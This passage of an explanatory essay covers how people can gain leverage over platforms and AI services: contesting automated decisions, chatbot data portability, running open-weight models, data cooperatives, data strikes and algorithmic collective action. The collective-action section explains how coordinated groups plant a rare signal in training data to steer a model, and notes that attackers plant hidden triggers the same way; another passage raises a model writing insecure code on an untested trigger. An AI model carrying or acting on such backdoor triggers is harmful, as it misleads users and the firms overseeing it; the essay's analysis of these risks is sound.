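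A single challenge can still change a general practice. One man's refused credit application led to a rule for credit agencies across the EU, and CK's case over a phone contract defeated a blanket exception for trade secrets in Austrian law. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the fine against Uber, and the company has stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, so Uber may have changed its system years before the fine, whether because of the investigation or for other reasons.

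In all these cases, people won wider changes because a court interpreted a rule that binds other firms or an organisation combined many complaints. These changes affected how firms must explain and review decisions, but did not give drivers a say in what Uber pays or borrowers a say in how an agency scores them.

The Dutch foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries who have worked through the app since December 2020. It accuses Uber of unlawfully automating how rides are allocated and how much drivers earn from them, according to its summary of the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The economic consultancy Oxera analysed trip data that the foundation had obtained through access requests. It provisionally estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year.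 The foundation commissioned the estimate for its claim, and no court has tested it. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to stop using the system in its present form and compensate drivers.

Lawmakers could also require a firm to check how its system affects people other than the one who complains. The Platform Work Directive partly does this by requiring platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how their automated systems' decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Under a similar duty for credit agencies, the one in Cologne would have to search its files for other people whose names had caused the same mistake.

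## Making it possible to leave: moving data, switching services and running one's own model

A person who wins a dispute over one decision is still subject to the same system. If other services are available, she can leave, and the possibility of her leaving can change how a firm treats her even if she stays.

Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and it is considering advertisements that would bring in another $1 a month from each subscriber who stays. It now earns $20,000 a month. If 30 people leave over the advertisements, it will earn $20,370, and if 100 leave, it will earn $18,900. The advertisements raise revenue only if fewer than 48 people leave. Now suppose that 100 subscribers would leave if moving took five minutes, but only 30 would if it took an evening. The company would then gain from advertisements only if moving were hard, so easier switching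 helps everyone who dislikes advertisements, including those who would never switch.

The threat of leaving has limits. A firm may lose little when a free user leaves, because it no longer has to pay to answer their questions. Customers also can't react to changes they don't notice. Hirschman pointed out that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the firm loses its most useful critics. A small group, such as GPT-4o's admirers, also has little leverage, however determined it is.

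### What ties users down

Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* attributes part of ChatGPT's lead to its early start, because people tend to stay with the chatbot that has their old conversations and remembers details about them. In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) compares this with social media, which people found hard to leave because their friends were there and their feeds had adapted to them. The adapted feeds are the closer parallel, because someone who leaves ChatGPT can still write to all her friends, and her ties are to her own history and habits.

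A user who has linked her email and calendar to one service, or built small custom chatbots there for particular tasks, will also have to set these up again when she switches to another.

Employees have the least freedom, because their employer picks the service and OpenAI offers no self-service export from its Business and Enterprise workspaces. Someone who has spent a year teaching a chatbot how she works may therefore lose all of that when she changes jobs. Employers have a fair reason to restrict exports, since conversations can contain trade secrets and customers' details, but a worker could reasonably ask to keep her own writing preferences, which aren't secret.

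### Moving out of ChatGPT

Suppose the woman in Dublin wants to move from ChatGPT to Claude. She can request her data in ChatGPT's settings. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, and the download link expires after 24 hours. She gets a ZIP archive containing her chats in JSON, a text format that other programs can process, and a viewer for reading them. Anything she deleted earlier is missing.

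Her memory, the facts and preferences that ChatGPT has stored about her, moves by a cruder method. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that asks the old chatbot to list everything it has stored about her. She pastes the prompt into ChatGPT and copies the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries. Because the list is ChatGPT's own account of its records, she should check it for gaps. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

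Users can move memories, preferences and "Skills" (saved instructions for particular tasks) between ChatGPT and Claude in either direction, but they cannot move complete chats, according to 蘇 (2026) in *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家*, a guide in the Taiwanese magazine Business Next.

Google's Gemini accepts more. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March that users could upload a whole archive of chats, then search and continue them in Gemini. But the launch excluded business accounts, under-18s, and everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so the woman in Dublin could not use it.

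| What she has | How it leaves ChatGPT | In Claude | In Gemini, where Google offers the import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | ZIP archive | She keeps the file, but the old chats do not appear | Chats she can search and continue |
| Memory and instructions | Text that ChatGPT writes on request | Memory entries, perhaps incomplete | Facts for use in later chats |
| Custom chatbots and settings | No general transfer | She rebuilds most of them | She rebuilds them |
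| The model's manner and abilities | They stay behind | Claude's | Gemini's |

Some of these losses occur even when a user stays with the same firm. A user who moves to a second ChatGPT account loses her memories, custom instructions and separate chats, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. She can upload her exported conversations only as a document for the chatbot to consult. No export can transfer what is in the last row of the table. *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), from the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes data transfers, argued that a model's weights and training probably shape the experience far more than one user's data does.

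Moving chats to another service also carries privacy risks. The new company's terms apply to everything a user brings, and Google may use imported chats to train its models, according to its page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that searches an exported file for sensitive subjects such as health and money, so that users can remove those chats first. It runs on the user's own computer, but requires installing the programming language Python and going through the conversations one at a time. Tech and Social Cohesion adds that a readable archive on a phone could be dangerous at a checkpoint for people in a conflict zone.

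### The law on moving and connecting

Article 20 of the GDPR has given people in the EU a right to data portability since 2018. A person can get the data she provided in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, have one firm send it directly to another. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, "provided" data includes what a person typed and did but not what a firm inferred about her, so part of a chatbot's memory may not be covered. Article 20 also doesn't require firms to accept incoming data, so Google could leave Europeans out of its import tool without breaching the article.

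Firms have complied mainly by offering downloads. Direct transfers remain rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative, which doubts that technical difficulty can still be the reason.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further but covers fewer firms. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as search engines and operating systems. A gatekeeper must give users free tools for moving their data, and must give other businesses continuous, real-time access to that data if the users authorise it. If a chatbot were designated, its provider would have to keep sending a user's data to the new service she authorised, rather than only giving her a one-time export.

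The Commission already applies the DMA to AI features inside services it has designated. Its first review of the law, in April 2026, added no new category for separate chatbots, but the Commission says in its *DMA Review* that it will assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category already on the list. Until it designates ChatGPT or Claude, neither has to offer real-time portability. OpenAI did come under stricter supervision in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. The resulting duties include risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but they do not make it easier for users to leave.

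The DMA has had more effect on interoperability between services. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that a rival assistant needs access to a phone's operating system to reach users, because most people carry only one phone. On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services on terms comparable with Gemini's. BTW Media reports that these features include voice activation and the ability to act across apps, and that most of the changes are due in Android 18 by August 1, 2027. A user could then say a wake word and have Claude, rather than Gemini, send a message for her.

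Google keeps some discretion, because five of the features are open only to services that pass a certification scheme it runs. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this change from the Commission's April draft. Certification may be sensible for software that can read a screen and press buttons in a banking app, but a body independent of Google could do the checking without a stake in who passes.

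Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, places substantial portability duties on social media services, and legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws. A version for chatbots would need different provisions, because a social media user wants to stay in touch with people on the old service, while a chatbot user mainly wants to keep her history and connected tools.

### How many people use these rights

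Nobody seems to have a good count of how many people use data portability tools. The European Commission reports that around 40 outside developers have connected to gatekeepers' tools, which measures supply. *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the Commission also points to users taking up these tools, but gives no number. Bird, Collins and colleagues at the law firm Freshfields judged in 2024 that portability rights generally did not play a major role in practice. Borem and Dusseault (2026), in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, blame tools that are hard to use, services that do not work together and a lack of trust between firms.

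People do switch chatbots when they are angry enough. During a campaign called QuitChatGPT in early 2026, many users changed services and Claude reached the top of Apple's app store, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. But the app store ranking measures downloads, not closed ChatGPT accounts, and many people may use both.

No law required Anthropic and Google to build their import tools. They built them to win customers from each other and from OpenAI. Firms have much less reason to help customers leave, so legislators would do more good by setting standards for exports than for imports. A useful standard would cover stored memory as well as chats, and would let employees take their personal preferences with them when they leave a job.

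### Running one's own model

An open-weight model gives people another way to leave a provider, because anyone can download its weights, or parameters, and run it on a computer they own or rent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places such models near the open end of a six-level scale. Fully open systems are at the far end because their developers also publish the training data and methods, as the Swiss public institutions behind Apertus do.

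The control inventory changes a good deal for whoever runs the copy:

| Decision | Whoever runs the copy | The model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | Writes the instructions, chooses the filters and can train the model further | Chose the original training, which still shapes the answers |
| Price and access | Pays for hardware and electricity | Cannot raise the price of a copy already downloaded |
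| Advertising | Decides whether there is any | No say |
| Use and retention of conversations | Decides what to store | Sees nothing, unless the operator sends it |
| Suspension of an account | Decides who may use the copy | Can only enforce the licence |
| Withdrawal of the model | Can keep it running for as long as the hardware lasts | Can stop offering downloads and support |
| Sale of the maker | Keeps the copy | A new owner may publish no further models |

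The maker also decides whether to release another version and under what licence. Licences differ widely. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. A user who never upgrades avoids the maker's later decisions but misses later improvements, and she has to find and fix faults herself.

An open model gives control to whoever runs the computer it is on, who may not be the end user. If a hospital installs an open model, its IT department can read the nurses' questions and remove the model they prefer. If a landlord uses an open model to score rental applicants, the applicants gain none of this control.

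### What it costs

A compressed model needs about half a byte of memory per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of the largest open ones, needs about 500 gigabytes and a server with several data-centre chips.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and a computer that can run the smaller model costs $3,000, or $750 a year over four years. If the computer draws 400 watts for two hours a day at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $58 a year, for a total of $808. That is more than three times the price of the subscription, for a weaker model. Someone who already owns a suitable computer for games or video editing would pay only the $58. These prices are round assumptions, and a buyer would need real quotes to make the comparison.

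An organisation of 500 people pays $25 a month per person, or $150,000 a year. A server for the trillion-parameter model costs $350,000, or $87,500 a year over four years. Running it day and night at 10 kilowatts and 15 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $13,000 a year, and half an engineer's time costs $90,000. The total is about $191,000 a year, or $32 per person each month. A second server, in case the first fails, raises the total to about $291,000 a year.

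One server could handle ordinary office use. If 500 employees each ask 20 questions a day and each answer has 500 word fragments, the server must produce five million fragments in an eight-hour day. That is about 174 a second, well within its capacity when it answers many people at once. Software agents that work for hours could need a hundred times as many fragments.

Both could also rent an open model from a hosting company, which charges by the amount of text. At $1 per million fragments sent in and $3 per million produced, 20 questions a day with 3,000 fragments of context each would cost one person about $33 a year. She gives up some privacy because the host can see her conversations. But if the host raises its price or drops the model, she can use the same model through another host. For most people who want protection against price rises and withdrawals, renting is a better bargain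 than buying hardware. Owning the machine makes sense mainly for those with secrets to keep, such as a law firm or a clinic, or with enough use to justify an expensive server.

### The gap in ability and the Chinese models

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. A gap of this size matters to a programmer who gives a model a day's work at a time, though hardly to someone who wants help with a letter to a broadband supplier.

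The strongest open models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They found that startups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

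A Chinese model that runs on an American company's own servers does not by itself send data to China, so it is less dangerous than a Chinese firm's app. But the company cannot detect everything the model learned in training. The model might slant answers about Chinese politics or, in the worst case, write insecure code when given a trigger that testers never tried. The warning about slow removal also applies to switching costs. A firm that has built its products around one model would find it hard to replace, even though nobody can take the model away, and the firm depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

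### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights protects users from losing the model, but it also worries safety researchers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model. It can't do any of these things with copies that others have downloaded. Solaiman notes that misuse of downloaded models is hard to track and that users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters.

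Supporters of open weights reply that keeping models closed concentrates power in a few wealthy companies, and that outside researchers can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly. They also argue that secrecy fails, because weights leak and attackers can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards just by sending it questions. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. Large models also need costly hardware, which keeps casual abusers away, although criminal groups can easily rent servers.

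A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied misuse meanwhile. Releasing in stages lets a developer stop before publishing the largest version, but the developer cannot recall the smaller ones.

These replies work well for a model that adds little to what people can already do with existing models and a search engine, but not for one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a single copy in the wrong hands would be enough. The case for releasing a model's weights therefore depends on tests of that particular model, which should include tests with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Even a good test can go out of date, because people may later find better ways to train or equip the model, and by then the released copies can't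 be recalled.

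## Pooling data in cooperatives and bargaining with it

People who leave a chatbot or a delivery app can often take their data with them, but one person's data gives little bargaining power. A data cooperative pools its members' records so that the members can set terms as a group.

### Why one record is worth so little

Suppose a city wants to estimate its couriers' average hourly earnings, and individual earnings typically differ from that average by €10. The typical error of an estimate from a random sample is €10 divided by the square root of the number of couriers in it, or €1 for 100 couriers. If one of them withdraws her records, the error rises by half a cent, so the city would pay almost nothing to keep her, but it would have no estimate if all 100 withdrew.

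The same arithmetic limits small pools. A delivery company with records from 10,000 couriers has a typical error of 10 cents, and losing the records of 100 couriers would raise that error by a twentieth of a cent. A pool has bargaining power only if it holds a large share of the records or something the others lack.

Data about one person also reveals things about other people. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, give the examples of a group photograph and a DNA test, which reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues (2022) showed in *Too Much Data* that such overlaps lower the price of data. For example, a drug company might be willing to pay €100 to learn about a gene from one of two sisters, but only €110 to test both. It can tell each sister that the other is about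 to sell, and offer her €10. If the sisters negotiate together, they can ask for up to €110.

Nicole and colleagues conclude that individual consent is inadequate and that groups should decide together. A cooperative only partly solves this problem, because its members' data also reveals things about relatives and colleagues who never joined and have no vote.

### Cooperatives, trusts and unions

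Several kinds of organisation manage data on behalf of the people it describes. The main difference is who decides.

| | Who decides how the data is used | What a dissatisfied person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, and the board they elect | Vote against the board, or withdraw her data |
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries | Take the trustees to court if they breach that duty |
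| Data union | Organisers who sell or negotiate for many people at once | Leave; whether she can vote depends on the union |

People use the names loosely. Project Liberty's *What is a data co-op?* lists Swash, a browser extension that pays people for their browsing data, as a cooperative but also describes it as the world's largest data union. One organisation can also fill two of these roles. In *Data Cooperatives As Data Trusts*, Werling (2026) compared two cases and found that member voting can take over a trust's main functions, particularly where most participants are small businesses.

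### How to found a data cooperative

Suppose 300 couriers want to start one. They have seven things to settle.

1. They need a purpose narrow enough to show which records to collect. "Finding out what each app pays per hour" would do, but "taking back our data" would not.

2. They choose a legal form and a country or state to register in. TRANSFER, a gallery for digital art that is turning itself into an artists' cooperative, spent a year on these questions and chose Colorado, whose law is popular with American cooperatives.

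3. Each courier consents to particular uses of her data. She can approve every project separately, which gives her more control, or give a standing permission, which gets buyers their data sooner.

4. They decide where to store the records. A central encrypted server is simplest. TRANSFER's artists each keep a drive in their own studio, with encrypted copies across the network in case one fails.

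5. The rules must say what members vote on and from when. User Cooperative, an American startup that is building a web browser, promises its members a vote on anything from the privacy policy to a sale of the company. To prevent an early takeover, it defers voting until it has 1.5 million members and has taken in $15 million. Until then, members cannot use the votes it has promised them.

6. They look for buyers who need the data and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere. The delivery apps already have the couriers' trips, so a city or a research group is a likelier customer. Mehta, Dawande and Mookerjee, in *Can data cooperatives sustain themselves?*, warn that online data marketplaces can compete effectively with cooperatives.

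7. The income has to cover the costs. If the city pays €20,000 a year, and a half-time programmer and secure storage cost €50,000, the couriers are €30,000 short, or €100 each. They can pay the difference themselves or ask a foundation for a grant.

A cooperative that makes a profit must also decide how to divide it. User Cooperative plans to pay each member in proportion to her clicks. If it made a profit of $10 million in a year and she made 20,000 of the members' one billion clicks, she would get $200. This formula pays people for producing more data. *Thinking of data as an economic good* (Purtova and van Maanen, 2022) reviews the economic literature and concludes that governing data as an economic good leads only to more data production, without achieving the other social goals its supporters expect. A member who joined to protect her privacy could reasonably object to being paid by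 the click.

### MIDATA and Salus Coop

Researchers from ETH Zürich and Bern University of Applied Sciences co-founded the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA in 2015. A person opens an account with the cooperative and deposits copies of her health data, which MIDATA encrypts so that only she can read it. A research group that wants to use the data applies to an ethics committee. If the committee approves, each account holder decides whether to release her data to that project, and she can withdraw it later.

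MIDATA account holders can become members for 40 Swiss francs. Members vote at a general assembly, which elects the management and the ethics committee and can change the statutes or close the cooperative. Account holders who do not join control their own data but have no vote on the rules. Research projects pay the cooperative, which reinvests any surplus in its services rather than distributing it to members.

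Many of MIDATA's users join through research apps. By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered for Ally Science, an app that recorded pollen allergy symptoms and where they occurred. Another app tracked the symptoms of people with multiple sclerosis. MIDATA was still operating in 2026, when it announced a medical award for SERO, one of the apps on its platform.

Hitzig suggested MIDATA as the model for chatbot conversations. *Paradox of data commons*, a 2026 study of several health data intermediaries by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, also praises its treatment of members, in a line that MIDATA chose to quote on its own website: "Undoubtedly, Midata's model empowers the people involved the most." But a model can give people a great deal of control without producing much research. Asking every account holder about every project takes time, and those who ignore the request drop out of the sample.

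Salus Coop, a health data cooperative in Barcelona, uses a standard licence that it wrote, instead of negotiating terms for each project. People donate their data for health research on condition that researchers share the results openly. The standard licence saves researchers time, but somebody has to check that they comply with it. Nicole and colleagues still counted Salus Coop among the better-known data cooperatives in 2025, though there is little public evidence of how much research its members' data has supported.

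### Driver's Seat

Driver's Seat was a cooperative of American ride-hailing and delivery drivers, separate from the New York ride service The Drivers Cooperative. It began in 2019, according to the DRK Foundation, one of its funders. Its app recorded drivers' earnings, hours and expenses and compared them with other drivers' figures, so members could see which gig app paid best and when. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that drivers used the app for free and that the cooperative sold combined data to local governments. Cities were sensible customers because they need to plan for traffic and parking, but the ride companies don't share their data.

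In 2022 Driver's Seat was expanding into three new markets and hiring engineers, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*. Mozilla, The Rockefeller Foundation and DRK supported it. By March 2024 its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory listed ten members, described its stage as "reflection and introspection" and listed its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. By September it had moved to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton University, as Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024) note in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*.

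Driver's Seat therefore seems to have stopped operating as an independent cooperative in 2024, most likely for lack of money. The app survived as *WAO Driver's Seat*, run by the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which promises to keep it free and lets drivers choose whether to contribute to research. Drivers kept a useful tool but lost ownership of it, and the Observatory has relied on a Mozilla grant.

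The Observatory's researchers have also shown that pooled data can be useful without a cooperative or a buyer. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union whose 2023 bill on pay transparency had failed. Some organisers blamed the failure on Uber's and Lyft's lobbyists, who could cite internal data while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. The researchers built a tool that collects a driver's trip history once she links her Uber account, and 45 drivers contributed 76,625 rides. On average, Uber kept 30% of the fare.

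The drivers had guessed 55%, which the pooled data showed was too high. The 30% figure is probably a little high too, because the researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money, such as some discounted rides. The union won a transparency law in 2024, and its organisers said the data had helped them word the law and get it passed. Calacci and colleagues caution that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise because they hoped to keep working with the researchers. The law requires companies to show the driver what the passenger paid as soon as the ride ends, according to *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, a notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The pool later grew to more than 800 drivers and 800,000 rides.

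FairFare's drivers can have their data deleted at any time, but only the researchers can access the whole database. The tool relies on an outside company, Argyle, to fetch the records. It could not cover Lyft at first because the Lyft data Argyle supplied did not include what passengers paid. A pool that copies its data from a platform can lose its supply when the platform changes what it shows.

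### Pools built on older cooperatives

Some newer pools start from cooperatives that people already belong to. The Kerala Food Platform, a project in southern India, grew out of the state government's response to severe floods in 2018. Its pilot in Ezhikkara worked through a cooperative bank with more than 1,000 registered farmers. Farmers enter details of their crops in an app. In return, they can sell through the platform above the market price and see other growers' combined data, which helps them decide what to plant. The bank and local self-help groups own and control the records.

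The farmers gain from better sales and planning, so the project does not have to find someone to buy their data. They also had reasons to trust the bank before it asked them for anything. But the state helped pay for the platform and trained people to collect the data, so the pilot does not show that a group of farmers could have managed it alone.

The Credit Union Data Exchange, founded in the United States in 2023, pools customer records from credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. Each credit union removes names and other identifying details, and all of them can then study the combined data. Approved outside companies pay for access, and the credit unions share what is left after costs. Only credit union executives sit on the exchange's board. Customers can influence the exchange only through their own credit union.

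### How many survive without grants

Nobody has published a count of data cooperatives. *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) reports that the sixteen experts whom the Project Liberty Institute and a partner interviewed in late 2024 thought data cooperatives were promising but rare and often small. The institute's fuller report, published in July 2025, found that most organizations founded as data cooperatives were still at an early stage.

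None of the cooperatives for individuals described here has clearly supported itself by selling data. At least three foundations backed Driver's Seat. TRANSFER has relied on grants, and User Cooperative was still raising voluntary contributions to cover its startup costs. MIDATA earns fees from research projects, but universities and hospitals run many of them, so part of its income probably comes indirectly from research grants. The Credit Union Data Exchange is more likely to support itself because its members are businesses that already pay for data analysis.

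*What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) examines six cooperatives and identifies four influences on whether they last: funding, their surroundings, what they offer members, and how far they depend on large companies' platforms. Driver's Seat had trouble with at least funding. Its failure suggests that occasionally selling reports to cities is a poor way to fund programmers' wages, but it does not prove that data cooperatives must fail, since most startups fail too.

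### What the EU offered

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines data cooperatives as services that negotiate terms for the use of their members' data and help members make informed choices about it. Members may be individuals or small firms. A cooperative cannot waive a member's personal rights under the GDPR.

The act created rules for data intermediaries, including cooperatives. An intermediary has to notify a national authority, keep the service in a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own purposes. In return, it can use an official EU label. The act also lets nonprofits register as "data altruism organisations", which collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. It provides no funding for either type of organisation.

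The European Commission hoped that independent intermediaries would reduce Europe's dependence on large technology companies. Open Future's *A closer look at data intermediaries and the risk of platformization* points out a contradiction in this plan, which still puts one central platform between the people who supply data and those who use it. In 2025 the Commission's public register listed at most a few dozen intermediaries across the EU's 27 countries, and only a handful of data altruism organisations. Most of the intermediaries were ordinary companies.

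The digital omnibus, which would also narrow people's access to their data, would repeal the act as a separate law and move a shorter version into the Data Act. Intermediaries would have to register only if they wanted to use the label, and the rule on separate legal entities would be looser. A small cooperative would have less paperwork, but the label would be worth less to it if rivals could do the same work without registering. The package does nothing about the shortage of income.

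### Withholding data

People can also use their data to pressure a firm without selling any. *Data Leverage*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, describes three methods. In a data strike, people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. They can also give their data to a competitor, or alter it so that the firm's system learns something different.

Data strikers, like individual sellers, have little leverage when the firm can manage with the data it still gets. If 3,000 of the delivery company's 10,000 couriers, chosen at random, withheld their records, its typical error would rise only from 10 cents to 12. A strike by every courier in one district would do more damage with far fewer people, because the company would know nothing about current earnings there. Organisers should therefore look for a group whose data the firm cannot replace, even if it is small.

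Strikers also have to worry about people who don't join. Delivery drivers for the American company DoorDash ran a campaign called DeclineNow, in which they refused orders that paid less than a set amount. DoorDash's software then offered each refused order to other drivers for slightly more. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. In the model, drivers' average pay always rose, but those who took part gained only when the company had few spare drivers. When it had many, the others picked up the better-paid orders while the participants waited. The paper suggests working in shifts, so that fewer drivers compete at any one time.

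### Changing what a model learns

A group that keeps supplying data can coordinate what it supplies. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and three colleagues worked out how large such a group has to be to have an effect. Their main example is a platform that predicts freelancers' skills from their résumés.

In the simplest strategy, every member makes the same two changes. She adds an unusual signal to her résumé, such as a rare punctuation mark at regular intervals, and she labels the résumé with the skill the group has chosen. The platform trains its model on everyone's résumés, including these. The group succeeds if the model then predicts the chosen skill whenever it sees the signal. Hardt and colleagues proved that

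S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- α (alpha) is the group's share of all the people whose data trains the model.
- S(α) is the group's success, meaning the probability that the trained model predicts the chosen skill for a randomly selected person once the signal is in her résumé.
- ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary, unaltered résumés that already look like ones with the signal.
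- Δ (delta) measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to some other skill. It is the largest gap between the probability of their most likely label and the probability of the chosen one, so it is never more than 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, which always predicts the most likely label. For that ideal model, ε is 0.

Suppose 100 translators coordinate on a platform with 10,000 freelancers, so α is 0.01. One ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains their punctuation mark, so ξ is 0.0001. Let Δ be 1, its worst case, and let the model be ideal, so ε is 0. Then (1 − α) / α is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. Multiplying 99 by ξ gives 0.0099, so the group succeeds at least 99% of the time.

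This happens because the model compares résumés that contain the mark. About 100 of those come from the group and about one from somebody else, so the group's label easily outnumbers any other, although its members are only 1% of freelancers. The rarity of the mark can matter more than the size of the group. With only 10 translators, the guarantee is still about 90%. But if one ordinary résumé in 100 already contained the mark, there would be 99 other marked résumés, and the guarantee would fall to 1% even with all 100 members taking part.

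Real models are not ideal, and an ε of 0.05 would take about five percentage points off the guarantee. A model whose training data included only 10 marked résumés might not learn the pattern at all. The guarantee also requires that members can set their own labels. Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for members who can change only the text. The researchers tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of real résumés from a freelancing platform. The results closely matched the predictions, and very small groups could steer the model.

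### Music fans and other experiments

Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner tested a related method in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). They simulated fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist more often. The fans each add one of the artist's songs to their playlists and coordinate where to place it. One strategy is to place it after rare songs, because the recommendation model has few other examples of what follows them.

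The researchers tested this on a recommendation model that a major streaming company had released. Groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs barely changed. This collective action is more attractive than putting a misleading label on a résumé, because the fans were honest about wanting to hear the song. But the experiment ran on a copy of the system, and the company was not trying to stop it.

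Later work found two obstacles to collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) showed that groups acting on the same model can weaken each other's influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studied models trained with differential privacy, which protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's record can influence the result. It also makes it harder for a group to teach the model a coordinated change.

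Attackers already use the same method, planting hidden triggers in training data to make models misbehave, and a theorem about small groups applies to them as well as to translators. Even without such attackers, a client who hires a freelancer because of a planted punctuation mark has been misled. A firm therefore has good reasons to filter out odd patterns, and once it does, the members may have to start again with a new signal. The method gives members some influence over the model's output but no right to a say, and the firm can keep trying to remove that influence.

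### Data that firms already have

The main objection to all these plans is that AI developers don't need the members' permission. They trained their chatbots largely on text that anyone could copy from the web, and a cooperative founded today cannot undo that training. If its members stopped posting in public, a developer would still have their old posts and everyone else's new ones. Even a million people would make little difference to a model trained on the writing of billions, by the same arithmetic as in the courier example.

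The objection is right about general chatbots. Nicole and colleagues partly concede it, accepting that data scraped in bulk may be good enough for broad uses such as large language models, but they argue that it fails communities that need accurate local information. The objection is weaker for pools of records that were never public or that go out of date. Health is the clearest case. Developers cannot scrape the web for a daily record of how thousands of people's allergies responded to the pollen around them. A shortage of diverse and well-organised data has long held back new treatments, according to PHG Foundation's *Data intermediaries for health* (2024).

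Uber already records its drivers' trips, so it would lose nothing if FairFare's drivers refused to share their histories with it. The drivers' pooled data was valuable to Colorado's legislators, who had no other independent figures. A drivers' cooperative will therefore usually get further by showing its data to lawmakers, courts and journalists than by offering it to the company. Patients who keep symptom diaries, by contrast, can bargain directly with those who want the diaries, because a study that needs next year's entries depends on the patients continuing to write them.

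## Giving users a say in how a firm's system behaves

Pooled data can give people bargaining power, but the firm still writes its system's rules. Some technology companies have let users or members of the public help set those rules while keeping full ownership themselves.

Whoever sets up such an exercise faces four choices. Suppose a chatbot company wants help deciding whether its model should offer opinions on politics. It can ask every user and hear only from those who bother to answer, or draw a random sample and persuade the people in it to take part. It can have them choose between two finished policies, propose principles, or pick the best of several sample answers. It must also choose a method for turning thousands of replies into one policy, and decide whether to promise to follow the result or only to consider it.

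### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 many users protested a change to Facebook's terms of service. The company withdrew the change and promised to let users help approve the replacement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, compared Facebook to a country and said it needed "a more transparent and democratic approach to governing".

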